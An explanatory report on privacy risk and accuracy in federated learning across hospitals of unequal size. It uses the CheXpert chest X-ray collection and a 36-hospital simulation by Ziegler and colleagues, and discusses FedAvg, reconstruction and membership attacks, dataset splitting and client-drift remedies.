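# Privacy Risk in Federated Learning on Medical Images: Unequal Hospital Datasets and the CheXpert Chest X-rays

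## Federated learning between hospitals and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several holders keep to themselves. When hospitals use it for medical images, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends the changed copy to a central server. The server averages the copies and sends the result back, while the scans stay at the hospital. A data holder is usually called a client, and the change it sends is called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Hospitals have their own reasons to want it. EU law puts health data in the most sensitive class of personal information, according to CVDLINK's *Linking health data with trust* (2026), written for a European health-data project. Labelled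 medical images are also scarce, because labelling them takes trained clinicians.

Hospitals in a federation rarely have datasets of the same size. The server weights each hospital's update by the number of images behind it, so a hospital with ten X-rays barely changes the shared model. But its update blends only ten images, which makes it easier, other things being equal, to trace back to a patient than an update that blends ten thousand. Each patient at the hospital with the least data may therefore face the greatest privacy risk.

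Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, simulated an extreme version of this by dividing two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (adults) and Mendeley (children), among 36 imaginary hospitals. Five hospitals each got a fifth of the patients in CheXpert's training set, and seven got a single X-ray each.

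### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, to the hospitals taking part.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and goes on to the next batch.
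3. Each hospital sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages them, and the average is the model for the next round.

Write wᵏₜ₊₁ for the model that hospital k returns in round t, nₖ for its number of training images and n for the total over all hospitals. The new global model is then

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

Suppose three hospitals hold 8,000, 1,990 and 10 images. Their weights are 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001. If local training at the smallest hospital raises a parameter by 1, its contribution raises the shared parameter by 0.001.

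McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a working network. They trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different 600 images. The average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone when both started from the same parameters, but it was bad when they started from different random parameters. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting all hospitals from the same model in every round.

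If each hospital takes one step on all its images at once, averaging their models gives exactly the same result as averaging their gradients. FedAvg also allows hospitals to take more steps between averages. With E passes over the data and batches of B images, a hospital with nₖ images takes about E·nₖ/B steps before sending its update to the server. Ziegler and colleagues used one pass and batches of ten, for at most 20 rounds, so a simulated hospital with 350 training images took 35 steps per round and a hospital with one image took one.

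### Why an update depends on the patients' images

The server has both the model it sent out and the model the hospital returned, so it can subtract the second from the first. If the hospital took a single plain gradient step, the difference is the gradient times the learning rate (the step size), and dividing by the learning rate gives the gradient. The only unknowns in the gradient's formula are then the hospital's images and their labels.

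A very simple model makes the dependence visible. Let the model multiply every pixel of an X-ray x by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability p that the X-ray shows a medical finding. Let y be 1 if there really is a finding and 0 if there isn't. With the usual loss function for this kind of task, the gradient for one image is

(p − y) · x

For a single image, the gradient is (p − y)·x, which is the X-ray multiplied by a single number. Anyone who receives it can display it as an image, though the brightness may be inverted. With several images, the gradient is the average of (p − y)·x over all of them. An individual X-ray is harder to make out in an average of ten, and much harder in an average of ten thousand.

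Real diagnostic networks pass the pixels through many layers, so an attacker can't read an image directly from the update. The attacker has to search for images that would have produced it. This search is called gradient inversion, and it can fail. But the update still depends on the images, however many layers the network has.

McMahan and colleagues recognised this from the start. They gave the example of a text model whose inputs are word counts, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal which words a person typed. They thought summed gradients from a large image network would be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, and will generally contain much less. That is correct, but the upper limit is the hospital's entire dataset, so it gives little reassurance if the dataset is one X-ray.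 Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, say that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy.

The small weight nₖ/n doesn't protect the small hospital either, because the server receives the unscaled update and applies the weight afterward. The server also needs nₖ to compute the average, and this reveals which hospitals are small.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

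Much of the thinking about privacy in federated learning comes from work on phones. Avent and colleagues call that setting cross-device and the setting with a few organisations cross-silo. They put the typical size at 2 to 100 clients for organisations and up to ten billion for devices. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also give 100 as the usual limit for organisations, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Medical imaging is at the low end. Most of the studies that Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025) review in *Federated Learning* have between two and about thirty clients, and FedAvg is common across every image type the review covers.

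The difference matters for privacy because a phone can be anonymous among many others. It will probably take part in training a given model only once, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that phones could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. A hospital is identifiable in the system and usually takes part in every round. In Ziegler's simulation, a hospital with one X-ray could send up to 20 updates, all computed from the same patient. Hospitals typically hold far more data than a phone does, so the average hospital's update blends more examples. A small hospital lacks both protections, because it has as little data as a phone and is still identifiable.

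The best-known systems in everyday use are still on devices, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who work on federations of organisations. Google's phone keyboard is an example. What hospitals and universities announced in 2026 looks more like research and construction than routine care:

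- A team from Essen, Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania adapted an adult X-ray model to newborns, using almost 3,000 images from 30 intensive care units in 20 countries. That is only about a hundred images per unit. idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, describes training step by step on each hospital's data, which sounds more like handing one model around than like FedAvg.
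- The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology showed that clinics can jointly train a model that produces synthetic CT images for planning radiotherapy of the head and neck. The group also tested whether someone could reconstruct patients' images from a trained model, as idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026) reports.
- Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform is still developing its federated system and is testing the privacy protections with partners, according to its own account, *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

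Boutros (2026) writes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that a project has to weigh the benefit of a larger sample against privacy risk, operational complexity and unexpected imbalances in the model's accuracy.

### How hospitals' data differ

Heterogeneity means that the images or labels follow different distributions at different hospitals. Such data is called non-IID. If the data were IID (independent and identically distributed), every hospital's images would look like random draws from one common pool. Avent and colleagues classify the differences by which part of the distribution changes.

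Label skew means that the mix of diagnoses differs between hospitals. A specialist lung hospital, for example, sees far more lung disease than a general hospital, even if a given disease looks the same at both. With feature skew, the images themselves differ. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, give the example of low-dose CT, where hospitals use different scanners and dose settings, which produce different patterns of noise. Differences between patients can also matter a great deal. In the newborn project, models trained on adults misjudged the position of a breathing tube by 4.30 cm on average, compared with 0.67 cm for the adapted model.

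Hospitals can also disagree about what a label means. Ziegler and colleagues had to merge two labelling schemes and assumed "for convenience" that "Normal" in the children's collection meant the same as "No Finding" in CheXpert. But the children's labels only separate normal X-rays from two kinds of pneumonia, while CheXpert has 13 kinds of finding. A chest with clear lungs and a broken rib could count as normal in one collection and abnormal in the other. Conflicting labels are a harder problem than different scanners. A single shared model can in principle learn the correct answer for an image if that answer is the same at every hospital. If the answers conflict, Avent and colleagues think that some tailoring of the model to each client may be essential.

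Client imbalance is a difference in the number of images hospitals contribute. For example, a university hospital with tens of thousands of X-rays may be in the same federation as a small clinic that contributes its first two. Avent and colleagues treat imbalance as a kind of non-IID data, but it is useful to distinguish it from heterogeneity because the two affect FedAvg differently. Imbalance affects how much weight each hospital's update gets and how many patients' data the update combines, while heterogeneity makes the hospitals' models diverge during local training. The two are easy to confuse when they occur together, as in Ziegler's simulation, where every children's hospital is small, with at most 350 training images, and all five large hospitals treat adults.

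### Who could attack, and what they see

The server is in the best position to learn private data because whoever controls it sees every hospital's update in every round, unless the hospitals use a protection such as secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator tries to learn private data from the updates. Ziegler and colleagues assume this too, and also that the attacker knows exactly how the hospitals train. A malicious server could also tamper with the training.

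Another hospital sees less. It receives the global model each round and knows its own contribution, but the other hospitals' updates reach it only as an average. In a federation of two this is no protection at all. If hospital A knows both dataset sizes, it can rearrange the FedAvg formula and solve for its partner's model:

wᴮ = (n · w − nᴬ · wᴬ) / nᴮ

With more hospitals, A can recover only the combined contribution of the others. Avent and colleagues think participants are likely to be the more important threat in federations of organisations, because the finished model often goes only to those who helped train it.

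If people outside the federation can use the model, they are potential attackers too. Some can only submit an X-ray and read the prediction (black-box access), while others have the model's parameters (white-box access). Neither group sees the hospitals' individual updates.

These attackers might have different goals. Reconstruction means rebuilding training images, or close approximations of them, from an update or a model. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, because anyone whose X-ray helped train the newborn model must have been in intensive care as a baby. Source inference means working out which hospital held a training record, which could reveal where a patient was treated.

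### Measuring accuracy with AUC

Studies of X-ray classifiers mostly report accuracy as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case (such as an X-ray with a finding) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose two X-rays with findings score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a positive X-ray with a negative one. The positive scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating the AUC doesn't require a cut-off score, and a hospital's AUC doesn't rise or fall just because it has more sick patients.

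The AUC is much less useful for very small hospitals. In Ziegler's simulation, seven hospitals had only three test images each. If one of the three shows a finding, there are two positive-negative pairs to compare and, ignoring ties, the AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If all three have the same label, the AUC is undefined. A single X-ray can therefore noticeably change an average that weights all hospitals equally.

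Researchers also use AUC to measure membership inference, with training records as the positives and unused records as the negatives. An AUC near 0.5 means the attack does little better than chance on average, though a few patients' records may still be easy to recognize as training records.

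## CheXpert and how it is divided among simulated hospitals

CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the most widely used datasets in clinical AI. Researchers who study federated learning divide it into parts and treat each part as a hospital. Because the images are public, they can attack these simulated hospitals without exposing private records, and they can compare the X-rays an attack reconstructs with the originals. But all the parts come from the same real hospital, so the simulation leaves out some of the differences between hospitals.

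### What the collection contains

The CheXpert dataset (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken between October 2002 and July 2017. Nearly all the patients are adults. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 769 training images show people under 19, while 44% show people aged 65 or over.

Each X-ray has 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities such as pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). "Support Devices" covers tubes, pacemakers and other hardware, and "No Finding" is for X-rays without any abnormality.

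Irvin and colleagues wrote a program to label the 223,414 training images from the radiologists' written reports, without anyone looking at the images. The program searches each report's summary for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled, then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. One positive mention makes the label positive. If there is none, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and a label with no mention stays blank.

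Uncertain labels are common. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is labeled uncertain in 12.8% of the training studies and positive in only 6.8%. Anyone who trains on CheXpert has to decide how to handle uncertain labels, and Irvin and colleagues found no rule that works for every condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting them as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, versus 0.811 when they were counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave the lowest AUC of the five methods tried, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

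"No Finding" follows its own rule. The program assigns it only if no abnormality is positive or uncertain, so the label itself is never uncertain. It applies to 10.0% of the training images. A support device doesn't rule it out, and in fact 39% of the "No Finding" images also carry the "Support Devices" label. It is also the label that the program detected least reliably. On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, its F1 score for "No Finding" was 0.769, against an average of 0.948 over all 14 labels. (F1 combines how many cases a program misses with how many it wrongly adds, and 1 is perfect.)

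The validation set is small, with 234 images of 200 patients, but its labels are better because three radiologists examined the images themselves and a majority vote decided each label. Labels from images and labels from reports can differ a lot. Chambon and colleagues compared the program's labels with those of radiologists, and got an F1 of 0.92 when the radiologists had read only the reports and 0.35 when they had looked only at the images. The samples were small (339 and 154 cases, respectively), but the gap is large enough that Chambon and colleagues warn against relying on report-derived labels to train image classifiers.

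### Access and later releases

According to *AIMI Shared Datasets*, a page from Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (AIMI), CheXpert is free for non-commercial research under data use terms, and researchers download it through the Redivis platform. Companies need a separate licence for commercial use. Garbin and colleagues add that CheXpert's licence rules out clinical use.

CheXpert Plus, the main later release, came out in 2024 and pairs about 223,000 of the X-rays with the full text of the reports. It provides the images in DICOM, the standard hospital format, and adds patient details such as race, insurance type and body mass index. Stanford released race labels for CheXpert because other researchers had found that deep learning models easily predict a patient's self-reported race from the images, according to Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data*. An X-ray that an attacker rebuilds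 could therefore reveal more than a radiologist would see in it.

### What a single hospital can stand in for

A researcher who divides CheXpert among simulated hospitals can choose how unequal the hospitals are in size. The researcher can also give one hospital more X-rays showing pneumonia and another more showing heart disease, or give one mostly frontal views and another more side views.

Differences between scanners are harder to simulate. According to Garbin and colleagues, Stanford used a limited number of X-ray devices over the years, and the original release doesn't record which device took which image. Even if the images were split by device, they would all still come from the same hospital's staff and procedures. Dividing Stanford's patients also can't reproduce differences in referral patterns, because a village clinic sees patients that a university hospital never sees. The labelling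 program probably makes similar mistakes at every simulated hospital, since all the reports come from one institution. Radiologists at different real hospitals may phrase things differently, which could cause the same program to make different mistakes at each.

Garbin and colleagues note that models trained on one institution's images may do worse on another's, so these gaps probably make simulated federations look more accurate than real ones. The effect on privacy depends on the attack. Rebuilding an X-ray from an update doesn't require hospitals to differ. Source inference (working out which hospital held a record) should be easier if each hospital's images have a recognisable look, so a simulation based only on CheXpert may understate that risk.

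A collection from many real sites would help. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported the release of ReXGradient-160K, which contains 160,000 studies from 79 sites in three US health systems. But *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) points out that public datasets rarely identify the site each image came from. Researchers therefore continue to simulate hospitals.

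### Dividing patients at random

The simplest method is to shuffle the patients and divide them among the hospitals. If every hospital gets thousands of patients, they all end up with nearly the same mix of diagnoses, but the mix varies among very small hospitals. About 10% of CheXpert's training images are "No Finding", so a hospital with ten randomly chosen images has a 35% chance of getting none of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A hospital with one image has only one class. Extreme client imbalance therefore produces label skew even when patients are assigned at random.

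Researchers often divide CheXpert by patient and then make the sites differ further. Sinhal and colleagues gave four simulated sites 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the patients. They made the first site mostly frontal views and enriched the third with intensive care patients, identified by keywords in the reports. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) divides the patients among 100 institutions and gives ten of them exclusive access to at least one rare finding (prevalence below 1%). The rarest of the 14 labels is positive in 1.3% of studies in the full training set, so the experiment presumably used a subset or a narrower definition.

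### Dividing by label with a Dirichlet draw

To control label skew with a single number, researchers use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. Let s₁, …, s_K be the shares of one class, say "No Finding", that go to K hospitals. The probability density of a particular set of shares is proportional to

s₁^(α−1) · s₂^(α−1) · … · s_K^(α−1)

When α = 1, all divisions are equally likely. If α is above 1, the product is greatest when the shares are equal. If α is below 1, the exponents are negative and the product grows as a share approaches zero, so most draws give nearly everything to a few hospitals.

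Suppose two hospitals divide 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are "No Finding" and 900 show a finding. The researcher draws hospital A's share of each class separately, and hospital B gets the rest. With α = 100, A's share has a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points around one half. With α = 0.1, one of the two hospitals gets more than 95% of a class in about three draws out of four. Typical draws could look like this:

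| | A's share of "No Finding" | A's share of findings | Images at A | "No Finding" at A | Images at B | "No Finding" at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 493 | 10.5% | 507 | 9.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 125 | 78% | 875 | 0.2% |

The draw at α = 0.1 changed the sizes of the hospitals' datasets as well as their labels, although the researcher only asked for uneven labels. If both classes had gone mostly to the same hospital, which happens about half the time, the other hospital could have ended up with a few dozen images. Varying α in this way also varies the size imbalance between hospitals, so it is hard to tell whether uneven labels or uneven sizes caused an effect.

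The same α can mean different amounts of skew in different studies, because studies differ in what they draw. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), on eye scans, divides each diagnosis among the clients, as in the example. *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025) instead draws a separate mix of normal and pneumonia images for each of five hospitals.

Chest X-rays are also harder to divide than simpler image collections because one X-ray can have several labels. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark that includes chest X-rays from another American hospital, processes the labels one after another, and each image ends up at the hospital assigned for its last label. In CheXpert, half of the images with edema (fluid in the lungs) also show pleural effusion. If effusion came after edema, all of these images would be reassigned, and the hospitals' shares of edema images would no longer match the shares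 drawn. The final split would depend on the order of the labels as well as on α.

Researchers may also discard draws that leave a client with too few images. *Efficient Secure Federated Learning via Information-Theoretically Secure Key Distribution* (2026) uses α = 0.1 on the NIH's chest X-ray collection and rejects any draw that gives a client fewer than 800 training images. Its clients ended up with about 7,100 to 23,000 images each. This rule is sensible for testing whether training works, but it removes the small hospitals, whose patients are likely to be most exposed. Habib, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) used Dirichlet splits on brain and lung scans in *CFL-SparseMed*, and they concede that such simulations may not represent real medical data.

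### Mixing in another collection

A third option is to give some hospitals images from a different dataset. This brings in real differences between patients and institutions, which neither a shuffle nor a Dirichlet draw can create. But these differences all come together, so if a model does worse on the second dataset, the cause could be the patients' age, the scanners, the diseases or how the images were labeled.

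### Why a patient's images must stay together

Whichever method a researcher uses, all images of one patient should go to the same simulated hospital. In CheXpert, 65% of the training patients have more than one image, and the 15% with six or more account for half of all images. If a researcher assigned each image at random to one of five equal hospitals, a patient's two images would have an 80% chance of going to different hospitals.

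If one patient's X-rays were split between hospital A's training set and hospital B's test set, the test score would overstate how well the model diagnoses new patients. Two X-rays of one person look alike, so the model could do well on the test image partly by recognising the patient's anatomy or pacemaker.

Splitting the images at random would also distort the privacy results. If hospitals A and B both have X-rays of the same patient, B's training puts some of that patient's features into the shared model. When an attacker then rebuilds the patient's X-ray from A's update, it is unclear how much of the X-ray came from that update. Source inference would have a more basic problem, because the question of which hospital treated the patient would have two right answers. Some real patients do visit several hospitals, but a random split would make this the normal case.

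Dividing by label makes the rule harder to follow. A patient whose pneumonia clears up may have one X-ray in each class, and assigning images individually can send them to different hospitals. The researcher has to assign whole patients instead, so the labels will only roughly match the proportions drawn.

### The 36 hospitals of Ziegler and colleagues

Ziegler and colleagues divided CheXpert at random by patient and added children's X-rays from the Mendeley collection. They used only CheXpert's frontal views, because the Mendeley images are frontal too. They split CheXpert's training set among five large hospitals. The 17 tiny adult hospitals have images from CheXpert's radiologist-labelled validation set, and the 14 children's hospitals have images from Mendeley. No patient appears at more than one hospital.

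| Source of images | Hospitals | Training images at each hospital | Training images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert training set | 5 | 26,344 to 27,325 | 134,266 |
| Mendeley (children) | 14 | two hospitals each with 350, 140, 70, 10, 4, 2 and 1 | 1,154 |
| CheXpert validation set | 17 | two with 10; five each with 4, 2 and 1 | 55 |
| All | 36 | | 135,475 |

Hospitals with at least ten images also held some back for validation and testing. Those with 10 to 49 images trained on about a third of them, and those with 50 or more trained on 70%. Hospitals with fewer than ten images used all of them for training. Including the held-back images, the children's hospitals have 1,686 images and the tiny adult hospitals have 125. Fourteen of the 36 hospitals have no test images, so accuracy can be measured individually for at most 22.

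The five large hospitals hold 99.1% of the training images. FedAvg weights each hospital by its share of the training images, so a hospital with one image has a weight of about 0.0007%. Of the 36 hospitals, 25 train on ten images or fewer. Ziegler and colleagues explain that these small hospitals represent institutions that share their data as soon as they collect it. The researchers targeted the 31 smaller hospitals in their attacks.

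The model was trained to classify X-rays as normal or not, using the label "No Finding" for adults and "Normal" for children. Ziegler and colleagues counted uncertain labels as negative. This makes no difference here, because "No Finding" is never uncertain and an adult X-ray with possible pneumonia doesn't get that label. The choice would matter a great deal for a model trained to identify the disease, because CheXpert has three times as many uncertain pneumonia labels as positive ones.

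The two age groups also differ in what "abnormal" means. In the children's collection it always means pneumonia, but in CheXpert's training set only 2.7% of images are positive for pneumonia, while 47% show a lung opacity and 39% a pleural effusion. The model therefore has to learn a broader meaning of "abnormal" from the adults than from the children.

The large and tiny adult hospitals also differ in how their images were labelled. Their patients come from the same real hospital, but a report-reading program produced the labels for the large ones, while radiologists labelled the tiny ones' images by examining them. "No Finding" applies to 10.0% of the program-labelled images and 16.2% of the radiologist-labelled images. Some of that gap may be chance, since the validation set is so small, but the labelling method could also contribute.

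The five large hospitals hardly differ from one another because they are random fifths of the same patients. Most of the heterogeneity in the simulation is therefore between adults and children, and the children's hospitals have less than 1% of the weight in the average. The largest children's hospital trains on 350 images, and the smallest of the large adult hospitals trains on 26,344, about 75 times as many. No simulated hospital falls between those sizes, though many real hospitals probably would, so the simulation can't show at what size in that range a hospital's updates stop being easy to trace back to a patient.

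## How unequal data affect the accuracy of the shared model

FedAvg only works if the average of several hospitals' models is itself a good model, which may not be the case when the hospitals have different patients or labels. Local training pulls each hospital's copy towards the parameters that suit its own images, an effect called client drift, and the average of the copies can be worse than the best model the hospitals could have shared. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) proves that client drift makes FedAvg slow and unstable, and proposes a correction.

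### Client drift with two hospitals

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and hospitals A and B have the same number of images. A's error is w², which is lowest at w = 0. B's error is 4(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10 and rises four times as steeply. The average of the two errors is lowest at w = 8.

If both hospitals train until they can't improve, A returns 0 and B returns 10, and the server averages these to 5. Both start the next round from 5 and return 0 and 10 again, so the shared model stays at 5. Its average error is 62.5, compared with 40 at w = 8.

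Fewer local steps reduce the problem. With a learning rate of 0.05, the shared model settles at these values:

| Local steps per round | Shared model settles at | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 49.6 |
| 35 | 5.1 | 61.6 |
| Until neither hospital improves | 5.0 | 62.5 |

More local training steps mean fewer rounds of communication, but the clients' copies of the model drift further apart. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) describes the same trade-off and warns that FedAvg may not converge if the clients' data are dissimilar enough.

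Even the best shared value, w = 8, gives hospital A an error of 64, when it could have had an error of 0 by training alone. Better averaging can't fix this, because no single value of w suits both hospitals and they would need different models.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies label skew, feature skew and very small client datasets as the main causes of this divergence in real networks. A hospital whose only X-ray is normal is an extreme case. Its model can reduce its error most easily by calling every X-ray normal.

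### The weights in the 36-hospital simulation

How far a hospital can pull the shared model also depends on its weight, nₖ/n. In the simulation of Ziegler and colleagues, the 36 hospitals have 135,475 training images in total, which gives these weights:

- The five large hospitals together: 134,266 / 135,475 ≈ 0.991
- All 14 children's hospitals together: 1,154 / 135,475 ≈ 0.0085
- One of the two largest children's hospitals: 350 / 135,475 ≈ 0.0026
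- A hospital with one X-ray: 1 / 135,475 ≈ 0.0000074, or about 7 millionths

Client drift probably has little effect on accuracy here. The five large hospitals each have a random fifth of the same group of patients, so their models have nearly the same optimum. The children's hospitals differ, but they have too little weight to shift the average much. The 25 hospitals with ten training images or fewer have 0.07% of the weight between them. Leaving them out would hardly change the shared model, so their patients take on a privacy risk that brings the other hospitals almost no benefit.

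The weights understate the imbalance because a large hospital also takes more steps per round. One of its X-rays makes up a tenth of a batch, and the hospital's model has a weight of about 0.2, so the X-ray's gradient reaches the shared model multiplied by about 0.02. At a hospital with one X-ray the factor is 0.0000074, so the same X-ray has more than 2,600 times as much influence at the large hospital. Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* that a method called FedNova corrects for unequal numbers of steps. Ziegler and colleagues also mention averaging after a fixed number of batches instead of a full pass over the data. But then large hospitals would send updates that blend only a few images, and such updates are easier to attack.

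### Accuracy without privacy protection

Ziegler and colleagues trained two standard image networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Both started from parameters that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Without any privacy protection, the shared models reached these AUCs on the hospitals' test sets:

| | Overall mean | Hospitals with CheXpert images | Hospitals with Mendeley images |
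|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.935 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50 | 0.938 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

For these results, Ziegler and colleagues froze the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. When they trained every layer instead, the overall mean was 0.947 for DenseNet121 and 0.916 for ResNet50, so freezing slightly lowered DenseNet121's mean and raised ResNet50's.

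The shared model does better on children's X-rays than on adults', even though the children's hospitals have less than 1% of the weight. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the children's task is easier, because every abnormal X-ray in that collection shows pneumonia. A hospital's AUC depends on how hard its own images are, so a high AUC at the children's hospitals doesn't mean that their updates shaped the model. It also doesn't show that these hospitals gained from joining, because Ziegler and colleagues report no comparison with models that each hospital trained alone.

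The overall means of 0.935 and 0.938 are also misleading. A plain average over hospitals counts a hospital with three test images as much as one with thousands. Seven of the 22 hospitals with a test set have only three test images each. These 21 images would get 32% of the weight in the average, while the nearly 29,000 test images from the five large hospitals would get 23%.

The AUC on three images can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single wrong comparison can lower a hospital's AUC from 1 to 0.5 and the average over 22 hospitals by 0.023. That drop in the average is as large as the biggest difference between freezing the normalisation layers and training them. Weighting hospitals by their number of test images would avoid this, but the average would then depend almost entirely on the five large hospitals, whose score is among the lowest in the study. Reporting the groups separately is more informative.

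The published overall and group figures also can't all be plain averages over the same hospitals. At most ten children's hospitals have a test set, and the five large adult hospitals certainly have a defined AUC. With the group averages in the table, this means a plain average over hospitals can't exceed 0.928 for either network, even allowing for rounding.

### Keeping hospitals' models closer together

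Li, Sahu and colleagues proposed FedProx, which penalises a hospital's model for moving away from the one the server sent. In round t, hospital k minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

Here Fₖ(w) is the error on the hospital's own images, wₜ is the model from the server, and ‖w − wₜ‖² is the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. When μ = 0, there is no penalty and the hospital trains as in FedAvg.

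FedProx reduces drift but doesn't remove it. In the two-hospital example, if both hospitals again train until they can't improve any further, the shared model settles at 7.1 with μ = 8, instead of at 5. A larger μ brings the model closer to 8, but each round then changes it less, so training takes longer.

Li, Sahu and colleagues reported that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous settings. They had phones and similar devices in mind, some of which can't finish their local training in time. FedAvg typically drops these devices, while FedProx uses their partial work, which may explain part of the gain. This benefit matters less to hospitals with reliable computers. The evidence for FedProx is weaker in medical imaging. In *Shuffle-Diversity Collaborative Federated Learning for Imbalanced Medical Image Analysis*, Gao, Lan and colleagues tested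 it on photographs of skin lesions with uneven labels. It got an F1 of 63.7%, against 66.3% for FedAvg with momentum (a version in which the server carries over part of the previous round's change).

SCAFFOLD, the method, corrects the direction of each local step. Hospital k replaces its gradient with

∇Fₖ(w) − cₖ + c

where cₖ is an estimate of the hospital's own gradient and c is the average of these estimates over all hospitals. At w = 8 in the example, A's gradient is 16 and B's is −16, so the average is 0. A therefore subtracts 16 from its gradient and B adds 16. Both corrected gradients are now zero at w = 8, and both hospitals train towards 8 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes this ideal case for any number of clients. In practice hospitals don't know the right corrections in advance and have to estimate them as they train.

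### Letting hospitals' models differ

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are both designed to find the best shared model, so neither helps hospital A, whose error at w = 8 is still 64. Other remedies let each hospital keep its own version of part of the model.

If hospitals differ mainly in how their images look, it may be enough to keep the normalisation layers local. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *FedBN* for cases such as scanners with different intensity and contrast. Each hospital trains its own batch normalisation layers and never sends them, and the server averages everything else. In a toy example with two clients whose inputs had different spreads, averaging all the parameters gave a high error, while averaging only the main parameter and keeping each client's own scaling worked very well. FedBN also did better than FedAvg and FedProx on a digit benchmark and three real-world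 datasets.

FedBN doesn't address label skew, as Mao and colleagues' benchmark shows. They divided images among five clients, once evenly and once with a Dirichlet draw at α = 0.5. On brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, FedBN's score fell from 75.3% with the even split to 57.1% with the uneven one. The average over all the methods they tested fell by about as much, from 69.0% to 51.5%. A new hospital also can't use a FedBN model directly, because the hospital doesn't yet have its own normalisation layers.

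On the same benchmark's chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the average over all methods fell from 64.5% to 54.2% with the uneven split, and FedAvg fell from 70.1% to 55.7%. If these figures are plain accuracy, FedAvg did barely better than a model that always answers "no finding", which would be right for 54% of the images. The uneven split also made the clients' datasets unequal in size, as Dirichlet draws usually do, so label skew may not be the only cause of the drop.

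A hospital can also adapt the shared model to its own patients after training, which is a form of personalisation, but the adapted model may lose what it learned from other hospitals' patients. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) measures this loss on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images in 100 classes. Two existing methods raised accuracy on the client's own mix of classes by 7 to 13 percentage points, but lowered accuracy over all classes by about as much. The paper's new method lowered overall accuracy by only 0.27 points, but raised local accuracy by just 0.08 points. Similarly, a hospital that rarely sees tuberculosis could get better results on its usual patients but worse ones on the rare patient who has the disease.

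Some newer methods try to get both benefits. Gao and colleagues share the main body of the network and pass the final layers from client to client, then let several sets of final layers vote on each image. This reached an F1 of 68.8% on the skin images, or 70.0% when only the best final layers voted. Tupper and Gagné (2025), in *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare*, train separate add-ons for general and hospital-specific knowledge. They call their results preliminary and claim only that they are competitive with existing methods.

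Hospitals with similar data can also be grouped, with one model trained per group. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) tests this on CheXpert with 20 clients, some or all of whose data changed during training. The clustered method CFL scored 60 to 65, compared with 57 to 62 for FedAvg, and did better in eight of nine settings. Two related methods, FedRC and FedEM, scored below FedAvg in all nine, so training several models doesn't guarantee an improvement.

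### Training across collections from several countries

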